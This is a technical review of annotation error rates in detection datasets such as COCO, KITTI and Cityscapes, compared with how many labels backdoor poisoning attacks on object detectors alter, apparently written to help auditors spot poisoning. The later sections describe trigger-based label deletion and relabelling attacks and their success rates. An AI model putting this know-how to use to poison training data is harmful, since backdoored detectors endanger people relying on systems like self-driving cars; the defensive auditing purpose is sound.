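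In Pascal VOC, annotators drew a box around objects that were hard to recognise, such as those identifiable only from their surroundings, but flagged them as difficult. The official scoring ignores flagged objects, so finding or missing one doesn't affect a detector's score.

The number of original boxes in an audit depends on whether flagged objects are included. The usual figure for the dataset is about 27,000, whereas Penquitt and colleagues start from 31,561. Flagged objects probably account for the difference of roughly 4,000. An auditor who loaded only the unflagged boxes and compared them with the validated set could wrongly count up to 4,000 additional boxes as missing because the loading step had excluded them. That is more than the 3,654 missing boxes that the re-annotation found.

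Some training programs drop flagged boxes before training, which turns those objects into background, so you can't tell from the annotation file alone how many objects the detector learns to ignore.

### Earlier re-annotations of COCO

Three groups had already re-annotated large parts of COCO, the first in 2022. For *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets*, Ma, Ushiku and Sagara chose five classes (car, chair, cup, person and traffic light) and collected all 80,067 training and validation images with at least one of them. A team of 135 trained annotators redid the boxes in 19 days, and seven inspectors checked between 30% and 60% of the work.

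Ma and colleagues told annotators to draw a separate box around each member of a crowd where possible. They attribute the larger number of boxes to this rule and to omissions in the original annotations, but don't say how much each contributed. They also redefined some classes. A chair had to have a back and seat one person, which excluded stools, and auditorium seats didn't count either. People in posters and reflections counted as people. Under these definitions, 1,922 of the images contained nothing to annotate.

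The labelling company Sama re-annotated all 123,287 images in COCO, using as many as 500 annotators at a time. *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (Zimmermann, Szeto et al., 2023) describes the resulting dataset, Sama-COCO. The annotators saw the original annotations and could keep, change or delete them, so the new annotations are not independent of the originals. Annotators outlined objects individually up to a limit and marked the rest as a crowd, but the limit changed during the project to save time and money. They were also told to ignore anything smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. Some took this to mean they should delete existing annotations of tiny objects, while others kept them.

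Sama-COCO has more objects than the original COCO in 47 of the 80 classes, and the 2026 re-annotation has more in 50. Zimmermann and colleagues nevertheless call Sama-COCO neither better nor worse than COCO.

In 2024, Singh and colleagues released COCO-ReM, their corrected version of COCO, which they made mostly with software and existing labels. A segmentation model first redrew each mask. The team inspected every redrawn mask in the validation images and repaired about 900, or 2.4%. A program then compared COCO with LVIS, which labels the same photographs. Wherever LVIS had more objects of a class in an image, the program replaced COCO's masks for that class with those from LVIS. For the validation images, the team also reviewed about 2,500 confident predictions from detectors trained on LVIS and accepted 1,056 as objects missing from the labels. The training images went through only the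 automatic steps.

| Re-annotation | Images | Original annotations | New annotations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, five classes | 80,067, mostly training | 394,620 | 569,309 | +44% |
| Singh and colleagues | 5,000 validation | 36,781 | 40,689 | +11% |
| Singh and colleagues | 118,000 training | 860,001 | 1,093,027 | +27% |
| Penquitt and colleagues | 5,000 validation | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40% |

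All of these efforts found that COCO leaves out many objects, especially objects in groups. Their counts of missing objects differ widely, even for the same 5,000 validation images. COCO-ReM gains few objects on these images because its team could add only those that LVIS contained or a detector proposed. LVIS is also incomplete, because its annotators labelled each image exhaustively for only certain classes and left the others unchecked.

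### How loose the boundaries are

Earlier work helps to judge whether the 21% of loose boxes in the 2026 results reflects careless drawing. Singh and colleagues describe COCO's masks as coarse, because annotators approximated curves with straight lines between clicks. The median IoU between their refined masks and the originals was 0.84. Zimmermann and colleagues found that Sama's outlines, which have almost twice as many corner points as COCO's, are tighter on average, but that the outlines they could match closely differ only subtly. Ma and colleagues give no count of loose boxes.

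The deviations in the masks are small, and they matter even less for boxes. For example, a mask that fills in the handles of a pair of scissors is wrong, but the box around the scissors is the same. Detector scores also suggest that the deviations are small. When Singh and colleagues tested four strong detectors on the original and refined masks, the scores were similar at an IoU cutoff of 0.5, but about 16 points higher on the refined masks at a cutoff of 0.9.

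Ordinary imprecision therefore rarely lowers a box's IoU below 0.5, the limit for a loose box in the 2026 comparison. Most of the 21% probably comes from group boxes and unboxed objects beside boxed ones. If so, COCO has far fewer badly drawn boxes than the figure suggests, and more objects without a box of their own.

It would be convenient if detector accuracy could settle which set of annotations is right, but the results conflict. Ma and colleagues trained and tested Faster R-CNN on their own boxes, and its mean average precision was 32.7, compared with 35.2 on the originals. All fifty detectors that Singh and colleagues tested scored higher on COCO-ReM than on the original masks. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a detector on each version of COCO and tested it on both:

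| Training annotations | Score on original COCO | Score on Sama-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original COCO | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| Sama-COCO | 38.4 | 40.9 |

On each test set, the detector trained on matching annotations did better. A high score therefore partly reflects annotation habits, including bad ones, that the training and test sets share.

### From validation images to training images

The 2026 figures for COCO come from the validation images. Applying them to the training images, where a poisoner would make changes, requires assuming that annotators worked equally well on both.

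Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated both the training and validation images of Pascal VOC, and their results offer some support for this assumption. Missing boxes come to 11.6% of the original boxes in the training images and 11.5% in the validation images, and loose boxes to 7.1% and 6.9%, so the annotators evidently took about equal care over both sets.

The best available check on COCO's training annotations is the work of Ma and colleagues, because 96% of their images come from the training set. Their re-annotation increased the number of boxes in five classes by 44.3%. The 2026 re-annotation of the validation images increased the number in the same five classes by 44.7%, from 16,263 to 23,530. The two groups defined some classes differently, so the close match must be partly luck. Still, there is no sign here that the training images are better annotated than the validation images.

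COCO's training annotations might be worse than its validation annotations. COCO-ReM's automatic steps increased the number of annotations by 12% in the validation images and by 27% in the training images. Either the training images are missing more boxes, or LVIS covers them more fully. Singh and colleagues don't examine the difference.

Other work on the training images counts faulty images instead of faulty boxes. For *Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025), Kim, Munsif and colleagues had a human expert sort 117,267 images by whether they were annotated correctly. They then tested whether a program could reproduce the sorting. It flagged 29,267 of the faulty images and missed 11,578, so the expert had found errors in 40,845 images, or 35%. The paper reports 44.9%, but that figure includes 11,776 images that the program flagged but the expert had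 judged correct.

Tkachenko and colleagues estimated much lower error rates. They checked images from the top, middle and bottom of their ranking and estimated that 5% of COCO's images have an overlooked object, 3% have a badly placed box and 0.7% have a wrong class.

They also took 2,171 images that had boxes from both Ma and colleagues and Sama-COCO, and compared these with the original boxes for the five shared classes. They counted an image as mislabelled if the two re-annotations agreed with each other but contradicted the original, and as correct if all three agreed. After judging the rest by eye, they found 251 mislabelled images, or 12%. Requiring two re-annotations to agree filters out many differences of convention, so the 12% is a more trustworthy measure of clear mistakes, though it covers only five classes.

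These per-image error rates can't be converted into per-box error rates, because an image missing one carrot annotation counts the same as an image missing fifty.

Kim and colleagues then corrected the training annotations automatically, using a detector's predictions and several filters. The new counts confirm that the same classes are incomplete in the training images, with annotated people increasing by 66%, carrots by 96% and apples by 234%. The exact increases are less reliable. Annotated bananas rose by 426%, from 9,458 to 49,705, whereas human annotators added only 85% in the validation images, so some of the new banana boxes are probably spurious.

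If the validation rates hold for the 860,001 training annotations, COCO's training set would be missing about 63,000 boxes by the strict count and 379,000 by the inclusive one. It would also have roughly 24,000 spurious boxes and between 12,000 and 55,000 boxes with the wrong class.

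## Error rates found in driving datasets

In the 2026 re-annotation by Penquitt and colleagues, KITTI looks even less complete than COCO. The number of boxes in its 7,481 public images rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. In a sample of 600 images, experts counted 5,908 visible objects and found that 41.5% had no original box, the highest false negative rate of the four datasets. Most of the missing boxes are in places where KITTI's annotators didn't have to draw any, and most of the objects without boxes are tiny, so this rate overstates how many objects the annotators missed by mistake.

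### KITTI's "don't care" regions

The table shows how the number of missing boxes depends on the "don't care" regions and on a minimum height. The new annotators labelled the "don't care" regions like the rest of the image. The table counts objects with at least 50% of the votes for their class. Percentages are of all original boxes.

| Minimum height of the object | Whole image | Outside "don't care" regions |
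|---|---|---|
| None | 22,710 (57.4%) | 6,650 (16.8%) |
| 25 pixels | 4,530 (11.4%) | 1,865 (4.7%) |
| 40 pixels | 1,179 (3.0%) | 545 (1.4%) |

About 71% of the missing boxes lie inside the regions, and 80% belong to objects less than 25 pixels high. Only 545 of the missing boxes are for objects that are both outside the regions and at least 40 pixels high, or about one for every 14 images. The same audit therefore supports saying that KITTI lacks 57% of its boxes or 1.4%, depending on which objects are counted.

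The 41.5% also includes objects inside the regions. Penquitt and colleagues give no false negative rate for the rest of the image, but we can estimate it roughly from their counts. If all 39,597 original boxes mark real objects outside the regions, the 6,650 objects counted as missing make up 14% of the objects there. The true share is probably higher, because some objects without a box were counted as loosely boxed and both groups of annotators missed others.

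An auditor also needs a rule for objects at the edge of a region. IoU doesn't work here. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high, standing entirely inside a region of 400 by 100 pixels, has an IoU of only 0.025 with it. In their 2025 audit of KITTI's pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues divided by the area of the object instead:

share inside = area(object ∩ region) / area(object)

The pedestrian in the example scores 1. The 2025 audit treated an object as outside if it scored below 0.5 with every region.

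The omissions seem to affect what detectors learn. YOLOv8, trained on KITTI's original boxes, scored 74.7 on the original validation labels and 26.7 on the new ones, even though the new labels included only objects with at least 80% of the votes. Grounding DINO, which can detect any class named in words, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues attribute YOLOv8's drop to a bias towards the original training data, and Grounding DINO's rise to objects it had already detected but that the original labels had missed.

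Counts of small objects are also harder to reproduce. Penquitt and colleagues randomly split KITTI's images into training and validation sets, so the original annotators' mistakes should be about equally common in both. But the new annotators found 2.9 missing boxes per image in the training set and 3.6 in the validation set. For objects at least 40 pixels high, the counts were nearly identical, at 0.158 and 0.157 per image. The difference therefore comes from smaller objects, and probably reflects how the new annotators worked more than how the original ones did.

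### Loose boxes and wrong classes in KITTI

The comparison found 7,167 loose boxes in KITTI, or 18.1% of the original count. Unlike the missing boxes, almost all of them (93%) are outside the "don't care" regions. Outside those regions, there are 6,698 loose boxes and 6,650 missing ones, and among objects at least 40 pixels high, loose boxes outnumber missing ones by four to one. Missing boxes are KITTI's main error only if the count includes both the "don't care" regions and objects less than 25 pixels high.

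As in COCO, some of these objects have no box of their own but overlap a neighbour's. Among objects at least 40 pixels high and outside the regions, 2,846 boxes are missing or loose, equal to 7.2% of the original box count.

Some other boxes may count as loose because they include hidden parts of vehicles. *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets* (2024), by Chan, Li and colleagues at the University of Warwick, lists boxes that cover an object's full size, including any part hidden by another object, as one of four common errors in driving datasets. Suppose a car would be 200 pixels wide in full view, but a van hides all but 80 pixels of that width. A box around the whole car and a box around the visible part have an IoU of 0.4, so an original box around the whole car would count as loose even if the annotator had placed it as intended.

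KITTI has the highest rate of wrong classes of the four datasets, with 1,026 cases (2.6%) on the inclusive count and 479 (1.2%) on the strict one. The separate expert check found five certainly wrong labels among 200, which gives a range of 1.1% to 5.7%. KITTI separates cars from vans and trucks, and pedestrians from people sitting, which are easy distinctions to get wrong. The new annotators counted 1,030 people sitting, compared with 222 in the original file, and 2,132 trucks, compared with 1,094. They had no official labelling policy to follow, so they may have separated the classes differently.

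### Spurious boxes, and a copy of KITTI with many more

Reviewers manually checked 849 of KITTI's original boxes that had no counterpart in the new set. They accepted 594 as real objects and rejected 255, or 0.6% of all original boxes. As with COCO, this rate is a minimum because the reviewers saw only a fraction of the unmatched boxes. The counts imply that there were at least 6,100.

KITTI MoSeg, a dataset derived from KITTI, has a much higher error rate. It consists of 1,449 video frames, and its boxes were generated from KITTI's three-dimensional ones, then linked from frame to frame. Chan, Li and colleagues checked its 7,459 vehicle boxes and removed duplicates, boxes that clearly enclosed no vehicle, and boxes whose vehicle was completely hidden. They report 612 incorrect boxes, or 8.2%, but their counts of the remaining boxes imply 630. By those counts, they removed 5.9% of the boxes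 in the training images and 12.6% in the test images.

Converting a driving dataset's three-dimensional boxes into image boxes can add errors that no annotator made. For example, a box around a completely hidden car can be correct in a three-dimensional map of the street but spurious in the photograph. An auditor with a converted copy therefore shouldn't rely on an error rate measured on the original.

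The Warwick group also re-annotated MoSeg under two other sets of rules. When the annotator boxed every vehicle that a person could identify, the total rose to 9,530. When the rules required a box at least 15 pixels wide and high and a minimum visible portion of the vehicle, the total was 7,756. At most 6,829 vehicles had a usable original box, so at least 28% of the identifiable vehicles had none.

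These totals depend on a few people's judgement. In the test images, the stricter rules produced 2,889 boxes and the rule to include everything produced only 2,852, which shouldn't happen if the annotators are consistent. The researchers estimate that roughly 10% of the labels were open to interpretation. When tested on the fullest labels, YOLOv5 still scored higher after training on them (0.844) than after training on the originals (0.753).

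### Pedestrians in KITTI

In their 2025 pedestrian audit, Penquitt and colleagues reported an error rate of "at least 18%", down from 24% in an earlier version of the paper. The 18% is based on 206 errors, all outside the "don't care" regions and all involving pedestrians at least 25 pixels high with a pedestrian probability above 80%. In 97 of these errors, the pedestrian overlaps no original pedestrian box, and in the other 109 the original box fits badly.

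The words "at least" are too strong, because the paper's table includes a stricter setting with a minimum height of 40 pixels. In that setting, the errors fall to 129, or 13% by the same formula, and only 42 of those pedestrians overlap no original box. With no height limit and no excluded regions, 683 pedestrians overlap no original box, compared with 896 that the original annotators marked.

KITTI's pedestrian labels seem to be worse than its labels overall. The 2025 audit found 206 pedestrian errors, equal to 23% of the original pedestrian boxes. The 2026 audit used the same 1,497 images and the same filters, and found missing and loose boxes equal to 14.8% of the original boxes across all classes. Part of the gap may come from people whom the original annotators boxed under another class, since the 2025 audit considered only pedestrian labels.

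The number of pedestrians in these images is also uncertain. The 2025 audit reports 1,567 and the 2026 audit reports 1,469, although several of the same researchers worked on both.

### Cityscapes

Cityscapes seems to have the most complete labels of the four datasets. Re-annotation increased its number of boxes by only 5.1%, from 62,649 to 65,856. That figure combines two procedures, however, because Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated the 500 validation images from scratch but only added missing objects to the 2,975 training images.

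| | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Original boxes | 52,469 | 10,180 |
| Validated boxes | 55,473 (+5.7%) | 10,383 (+2.0%) |
| Missing boxes | 4,007 (7.6%) | 1,242 (12.2%) |
| Loose boxes | 1,130 (2.2%) | 1,255 (12.3%) |
| Wrong classes | 21 (0.04%) | 64 (0.6%) |
| Boxes rejected as spurious | No review | 212 (2.1%) |

The training labels are unlikely to be so much better than the validation labels. If an annotator accepts every existing box, a badly placed one stays in the validated set and matches the original perfectly. Wrong classes could still be found, because people voted on the original boxes too. However, the class suggested to them was presumably the one the box already had.

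The table lists 4,007 missing and 1,130 loose boxes in the training images. If the original annotators made errors at the same rate in the training and validation images, the training images would have about 6,400 missing and 6,500 loose boxes. The validation figures are the better ones for an auditor to use. The experts' own count supports them, since 11.1% of the 11,594 objects they saw in the validation images had no original box. On the strict count, the validation images have 483 missing boxes (4.7%), 571 loose boxes (5.6%) and 42 wrong classes (0.4%).

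The training images may also contain spurious boxes that nobody has looked for. The annotators added about 5,100 objects, but the total grew by only 3,004. Roughly 2,100 original boxes, or 4%, must therefore have been dropped because no class received more than half of the votes. Many of these probably mark real objects that are too distant or too obscured to identify, but only a review could show how many enclose nothing.

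The 2% net growth in the validation images also combines large increases and decreases in individual classes. Bicycles rose by 59%, from 1,175 to 1,872, while cars fell by 13%, from 4,667 to 4,074. Penquitt and colleagues attribute the fall in cars to uncertain labels that failed the vote. In the training images, bicycles rose by 39%, which accounted for almost half of the net gain.

Bicycles often stand in dense rows, which the original annotators could mark with a single group label. The comparison left out group labels, so some of the added bicycles may already have been inside one, but Penquitt and colleagues don't report how many.

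### Boxes drawn from laser scans

In many newer driving datasets, annotators fit three-dimensional boxes to points measured by lidar, a sensor that scans its surroundings with laser pulses. This leads to a kind of error that annotations of photographs don't have.

A rotating lidar can take 100 milliseconds to complete a scan, during which a car on a motorway moves about three metres. The dataset gives one reference time for all boxes in the scan, but the laser may have hit a given car earlier or later. If an annotator fits the box to the points without correcting for this, the box is off by roughly the car's speed times the time difference, which is 0.9 metres for a car moving at 30 metres per second and a difference of 30 milliseconds.

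*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) estimated this error in ten sequences each from Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private dataset. The paper's program searched for box positions that fitted both the laser points and a physically plausible path. The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the corrected ones. The error was mostly along the direction of travel and grew with speed, but didn't depend on distance from the recording vehicle.

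Seen from above, shifting the box around a 4.5-metre car by 0.9 metres along the car's length lowers the IoU to 0.67, and shifting it by 2.5 metres lowers the IoU to 0.29. Under the 2026 re-annotation's cutoff of 0.5, the first box would count as correct and the second as loose.

These errors follow a regular pattern that nobody intended. The boxes tend to be ahead of the vehicles in Argoverse 2 and behind them in the other two datasets, because the datasets place the reference time at different points in the scan.

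These figures aren't error rates for whole datasets. The Argoverse 2 sequences were the ten with the fastest traffic, the results cover only objects moving at 3 metres per second or more, and errors were measured against the program's own estimate. Justo Miro and colleagues point out that most other driving datasets don't publish the time of each laser point, which makes this error very hard to diagnose.

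Boxes can also be the wrong size. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) describes a method that uses a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, to identify a vehicle's make and model. A program then compares the box with the factory dimensions. In the Waymo Open Dataset, the method found a Toyota Prius whose box was 0.4 metres too wide because it included the side mirrors, and a Ford pickup whose box was 0.92 metres too tall, apparently because of an antenna. Including the Prius's mirrors could equally be a labelling convention, since drivers need to allow for mirrors in narrow gaps.

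### nuScenes, Waymo and BDD100K

Three of the most widely used driving datasets seem to have had no full re-annotation comparable to the work on KITTI. The available evidence comes from the makers' descriptions of their quality checks and a few searches for suspicious labels.

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually detailed account by the dataset's makers. It reports that the contractor Scale AI labelled the data and ran several rounds of quality checks, which it did not document. The nuScenes team then checked the class and size of every tracked object, and the position and orientation of every box. They also found several missing annotations by making videos of each scene with the boxes drawn in. They give no error rate from before or after these corrections. Chan, Li and colleagues show that the published dataset still has vehicles without boxes and boxes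 without vehicles, but they give only examples.

Two of nuScenes' rules can mislead an auditor who looks only at the photographs. The makers discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, so a distant car can be visible in the picture but have no box. They also kept boxes for objects that lidar or radar detected but the camera couldn't see, which look spurious in the photograph. KITTI marks unlabelled areas with a region, but nuScenes doesn't, so an auditor can't tell from the picture whether a box is missing because of the rule or an oversight.

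The Waymo Open Dataset may be cleaner. Its makers state in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) that experienced annotators labelled all vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the camera images, followed by several rounds of verification. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) offers some outside support. Its program scored annotations by plausibility and, using the same cutoff for both datasets, flagged 878 in part of Waymo (0.4%) and 25,144 in COCO (2.8%) for manual review. These are suspected errors, not confirmed ones, so the figures are better for comparing the two datasets than for estimating the error rate of either.

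For BDD100K, the best available evidence is still the 34 errors that Schubert and colleagues confirmed, which don't give a rate.

### Rates per image and per scene

The most alarming figures for driving datasets are for faulty images or scenes, not faulty boxes. Roboflow (2020), a computer vision software company, checked 15,000 images from a dataset that the online school Udacity had released for a self-driving car project and found problems in 4,986 (33%). Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no box, and 217 images contained objects but no annotations. Some boxes were duplicates, far too large or drawn around nothing.

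A group from Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute reported an even higher rate for scenes, which are short recordings of traffic. BigDATAwire's *Stanford Researchers Detail New Method for Error Detection in Perception Data* quotes the group's blog as saying that over 70% of the validation scenes in one dataset were missing at least one box. The underlying paper, *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022), identifies the dataset as Lyft's Level 5 and gives the count as 32 of 46 scenes, or 69.6%.

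One error is enough to make an image or a scene faulty, so these rates rise with the number of objects. If each object has the same chance q of an error, independently of the others, the chance that a scene with n objects has at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

| Objects in the image or scene | Share with at least one error, if 1% of objects have one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 7 | 7% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
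| 300 | 95% |

If 70% of scenes contain at least one labelling error, the error rate per object would be about 1.2% with 100 objects in each scene, or 0.4% with 300. Kang and colleagues don't report the number of objects per scene, so nobody can work out the actual rate from their figure. It is probably higher than this calculation gives, because the calculation treats errors as independent and they tend to cluster. Kang and colleagues write that the Lyft data had too many errors to count box by box.

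Another formula allows for clustering:

errors per object = f × k / m

The error rate per object is fk/m, where f is the share of images with an error, k is the average number of errors in a faulty image, and m is the average number of objects per image. For the Udacity data, f is 0.33. Roboflow's corrected version, *Udacity Self Driving Car Dataset* (2020), has 97,942 labels, so m is about 6.5. The rate per object would be 5.1% if every faulty image had exactly one error, and 15% if each had three. Roboflow doesn't report k, so 5.1% is only a rough minimum. The corrected labels still contain many duplicate boxes, especially around traffic lights, which makes m slightly too high.

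In recordings, errors can also be counted by track, the series of boxes that follows one object through time. If annotators label two frames per second, as in nuScenes, a car they overlook for 15 seconds accounts for 30 missing boxes but only one missing track. Kang and colleagues completely checked one 15-second scene of their own and found 24 missing tracks. One of their examples of a missing track is a motorcycle close to the recording vehicle, visible for less than a second, that both the labelling company and a first internal audit overlooked. The group also searched for gaps within otherwise labelled tracks and found only one.

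KITTI's error rate also depends on whether it is measured by box or by image. The 545 missing boxes for tall objects outside the "don't care" regions equal 1.4% of the original boxes, but they could affect up to 7.3% of the images.

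## How many annotations a poisoning attack changes

Papers on attacks usually report a "poisoning rate", the share of training images that the attacker alters. This measure comes from research on image classifiers, where each image has exactly one label, so the share of altered images equals the share of altered labels. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, for example, divides the number of images with falsified labels by the total number of images. In a detection dataset, a poisoned image may contain one altered box or twenty, so an auditor has to convert the poisoning rate into the share of boxes that were altered before comparing it with the error rates for COCO or KITTI.

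The conversion is:

edited-box share = P × e / m

A poisoning attack changes a share Pe/m of the training set's annotations, where P is the share of images poisoned, e is the average number of annotations changed in each poisoned image, and m is the average number of annotations per image in the whole training set. COCO's training set has 860,001 annotations on 118,287 images, so m is about 7.3. If an attacker poisons 10% of the images and changes one box in each, 1.4% of the annotations change. If the attacker relabels every box in those images, about 10% change.

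Most papers report P but not e, and some use "poisoning rate" to mean something else. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) re-tested several attacks and found three meanings: a share of images, a share of the objects large enough to carry a trigger, and the chance of adding a fake object to an empty part of an image. In COCO, a rate of 5% means about 43,000 altered boxes if it is a share of all objects, but only 5,900 if it is a share of images with one altered box each.

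### The umbrella attack on COCO

Zhao and colleagues give enough detail to work out the edited-box share of a label-only attack. Their trigger is a person under an umbrella held overhead, a scene that COCO's photographs already contain. They found 3,645 such pairs of a person and an umbrella in 1,779 training images. P is therefore 1,779 / 118,287, or 1.5%, and e is 3,645 / 1,779, or 2.05 if the attacker changes one box per pair:

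0.0150 × 2.05 / 7.27 = 0.0042

Deleting the person's box from every pair removes about 0.4% of COCO's training annotations, or one box in 236. The true figure may be slightly lower, because a person under two overlapping umbrellas belongs to two pairs but has only one box to delete. It can't be lower than 0.2%, since each of the 1,779 images loses at least one box. In another version of the attack, the attacker alters both the person's box and the umbrella's, for a total of up to 7,290 boxes, or 0.8%.

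An attacker who controls only the labels can't raise these numbers at will, because the attack works only on photographs that already show the trigger. COCO has 1,779 photographs that show this one. To change more boxes, the attacker would have to choose a more common scene as the trigger.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, on the poisoned labels and tested them on nine videos they filmed themselves. One version of the attack is meant to make the detector miss the person, and the other to make it report a stop sign instead. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded, averaged over the videos in each group. The ranges span the results for the two detectors.

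| Test | Person disappears | Person becomes a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Six videos, umbrella held steadily overhead | 98.8–99.7% | 99.2–99.7% |
| Three videos, umbrella overhead in varying positions | 95.4–95.9% | 96.6–98.0% |
| The same three videos, frames without the trigger | 0.5–1.6% | 1.1–3.9% |

On ordinary COCO images, the poisoned detectors scored at most 0.9 points lower than clean ones.

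The success rates are less reliable than the number of frames suggests. The three videos with varying positions contain thousands of frames, but they show only two people and two umbrellas, and at 60 frames per second neighbouring frames are almost identical. The videos establish that the backdoor works in these scenes, but not how often it would work on other people in other streets.

Zhao and colleagues also write that the attack is effective only if the attacker poisons more than 0.9% of the images. At two boxes per image, that is about 2,200 boxes, or 0.25% of all annotations. In their experiment, the success rate climbed with the share of poisoned images, then levelled off at about 0.9% of images, so an attack below that level is weaker but not necessarily harmless. The experiment covered relabelling but not deletion, and used only one detector and one video. A different trigger might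 need more images or fewer.

### Other attacks on detectors

Most of the other attacks with a known rate change a larger share of the boxes. The early paper *BadDet* (Chan and colleagues) poisoned between 10% and 30% of the images. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) pasted a white patch onto randomly selected objects and shrank their boxes to zero width and height, to make the detector miss any object with such a patch, whatever its class. *Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) added labels that overlap an object's real box. These interfere with the step in which a detector discards all but one of several overlapping predictions. The trigger is an overlap between two real objects, such as a person in front of a sheep.

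The table compares these attacks on COCO, with the edited-box shares calculated from the formula above.

| Edit | Attack | Published rate | Edited-box share | Reported success | What else the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Zhao and colleagues | 1.5% of images | 0.2–0.4% | 95–100% | Nothing |
| Deletion | Chan and colleagues | 20% of images | At least 2.8%, probably over 6% | 57–80% | Images |
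| Deletion, by shrinking to zero | Luo and colleagues | 5% of objects | 5% | No count of vanished objects | Images |
| Insertion | Chan and colleagues | 10% of images | 1.4% | 95–96% | Images |
| Insertion, to create a phantom object | Huo and colleagues | Up to 9% of images | Up to 2.5% | 78–89% | Training procedure |
| Insertion, to change an object's class | Huo and colleagues | Up to 9% of images | Up to 1.3% | 82–89% | Training procedure |
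| Relabelling | Zhao and colleagues | 1.5% of images | 0.2–0.4% | 97–100% | Nothing |
| Relabelling, one patch per object | Chan and colleagues | 30% of images | About 21% | 59–63% | Images |
| Relabelling, one patch per image | Chan and colleagues | 30% of images | About 21% | 47–49% | Images |

Some of these shares rest on assumptions. The share is simple to calculate for the insertion attack by Chan and colleagues, which adds exactly one box to each poisoned image. Their relabelling attacks change every object in a poisoned image to a "person", but people already account for about 30% of the boxes in COCO's validation images. If the training images are similar and the attacker poisons a random 30% of them, the attack relabels about 70% of the boxes in those images, or about 21% of all boxes in the dataset.

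Their deletion attack removes every person's box from each poisoned image. If each image had one person, the attack would edit 2.8% of the boxes. COCO's validation images have 2.2 people on average, which would raise the share to 6%. The true share is probably higher, because the attacker can use only images with at least one person.

Attacks that change few annotations can succeed more often than attacks that change many. Chan and colleagues added only one box per image and made detectors report nonexistent people in over 95% of attempts, but relabelling about a fifth of the dataset worked little more than half the time. They explain that a detector only has to learn the trigger's appearance to report a nonexistent object, but to miss a real one it has to learn that the trigger cancels the object's own features. They attribute the weak relabelling results on COCO to its many small objects.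 On Pascal VOC, the version with a patch on each object succeeded in 76–88% of cases.

An attacker has fewer images to poison when the target class is rare. Chan and colleagues poisoned 20% of the Pascal VOC images to make people disappear, but only 1% to make sheep disappear. The attack hid 67% of the people and 37% of the sheep. With a detector trained on clean data, the patch alone hid about 5% of the sheep.

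A poisoned dataset can also cause harm after someone has stopped using it. Chan and colleagues trained detectors on poisoned COCO data and then fine-tuned them on clean Pascal VOC data. The insertion attack still worked in 92–94% of cases and the deletion attack in 51–63%, while the relabelling attacks dropped to 14–18%. An audit of the fine-tuning data would have found no poisoning, so if a detector starts from somebody else's weights, the auditor also needs to know what data produced them.

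The figures for Huo and colleagues are upper limits, because *Phantom*'s supplementary material puts the ratio of poisoned to clean images at no more than 0.1, or at most one poisoned image in eleven. The attacker adds one label to change an object's class or shift its reported position, two to create a phantom object, and none to make an object disappear. The attacker also changes the training procedure in every case. The disappearance attack depends on that change alone, so an auditor who had only the annotation file could not discover it.

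The success rates on COCO are also less precise than they look. Each one matches a multiple of 1/65 when rounded to the decimal place given, which suggests that the test had only about 65 cases.

### What the early success rates missed

The early results of Chan and colleagues and of Luo and colleagues need some correction. In their 2026 paper *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues, a different group despite the title, repeated both attacks and found that the original measurements had missed many failures.

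Luo and colleagues judged their attack only by mean average precision. On test images in which every object carried the patch, Faster R-CNN scored 35.2 after clean training and 10.6 after poisoned training. The score also falls if the detector draws two boxes around one object or places a box slightly to one side, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the detector missed the objects. In the repeated test, Faster R-CNN scored only 3.8 on such images but still found 56% of the objects.

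Chan and colleagues counted a relabelling attack as successful whenever the detector reported the attacker's class, even if it also reported the correct class for the same object. This can overstate the attack's effect, because a self-driving car that receives both "person" and "stop sign" for the same pedestrian may still brake.

Dunnett and colleagues therefore checked each object separately, and for relabelling they also counted how often the detector still reported the original class. The table shows their results on COCO for three detectors.

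| Attack and measure | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes shrunk to zero: objects that vanished | 28.7% | 44.4% | 97.9% |
| Boxes deleted outright: objects that vanished | 35.1% | 39.7% | 97.4% |
| Relabelling: objects reported as the attacker's class | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Relabelling: objects still reported as their own class | 75.9% | 44.7% | 58.3% |

The deletion attacks therefore worked well on only one of the three detectors. Shrinking boxes to zero also cut Faster R-CNN's score on clean images from 37.0 to 20.4, a drop that any routine test would have caught.

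Making more edits doesn't seem to make these attacks work well. Luo and colleagues state a poisoning rate of 5% for the original zero-size attack, but Dunnett and colleagues give it as 25%, so the weak results in the table probably come from more edits than the original paper used. In further tests on a traffic-sign dataset, Dunnett and colleagues raised the poisoning rates to the maximum. Deletion became somewhat more effective, but the detectors got much worse at their normal task. FCOS and Faster R-CNN still detected some relabelled signs as both classes, even when the attacker had poisoned every usable image.

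The attack is even harder to carry out with real objects. When Dunnett and colleagues tested traffic-sign detectors trained with annotations deleted outright on photographs of signs with a physical trigger, DINO missed 70% of the signs, YOLOv5 36%, FCOS 15% and Faster R-CNN under 1%.

They conclude that poisoned data alone doesn't reliably make objects disappear, and that it works for relabelling only with certain detectors. Their attack adds a penalty during training whenever the detector recognises an object that carries the trigger. It made 97–98% of the objects in COCO vanish for all three detectors, but it requires control of the training process, which a labeller or someone who re-hosts a dataset doesn't have.

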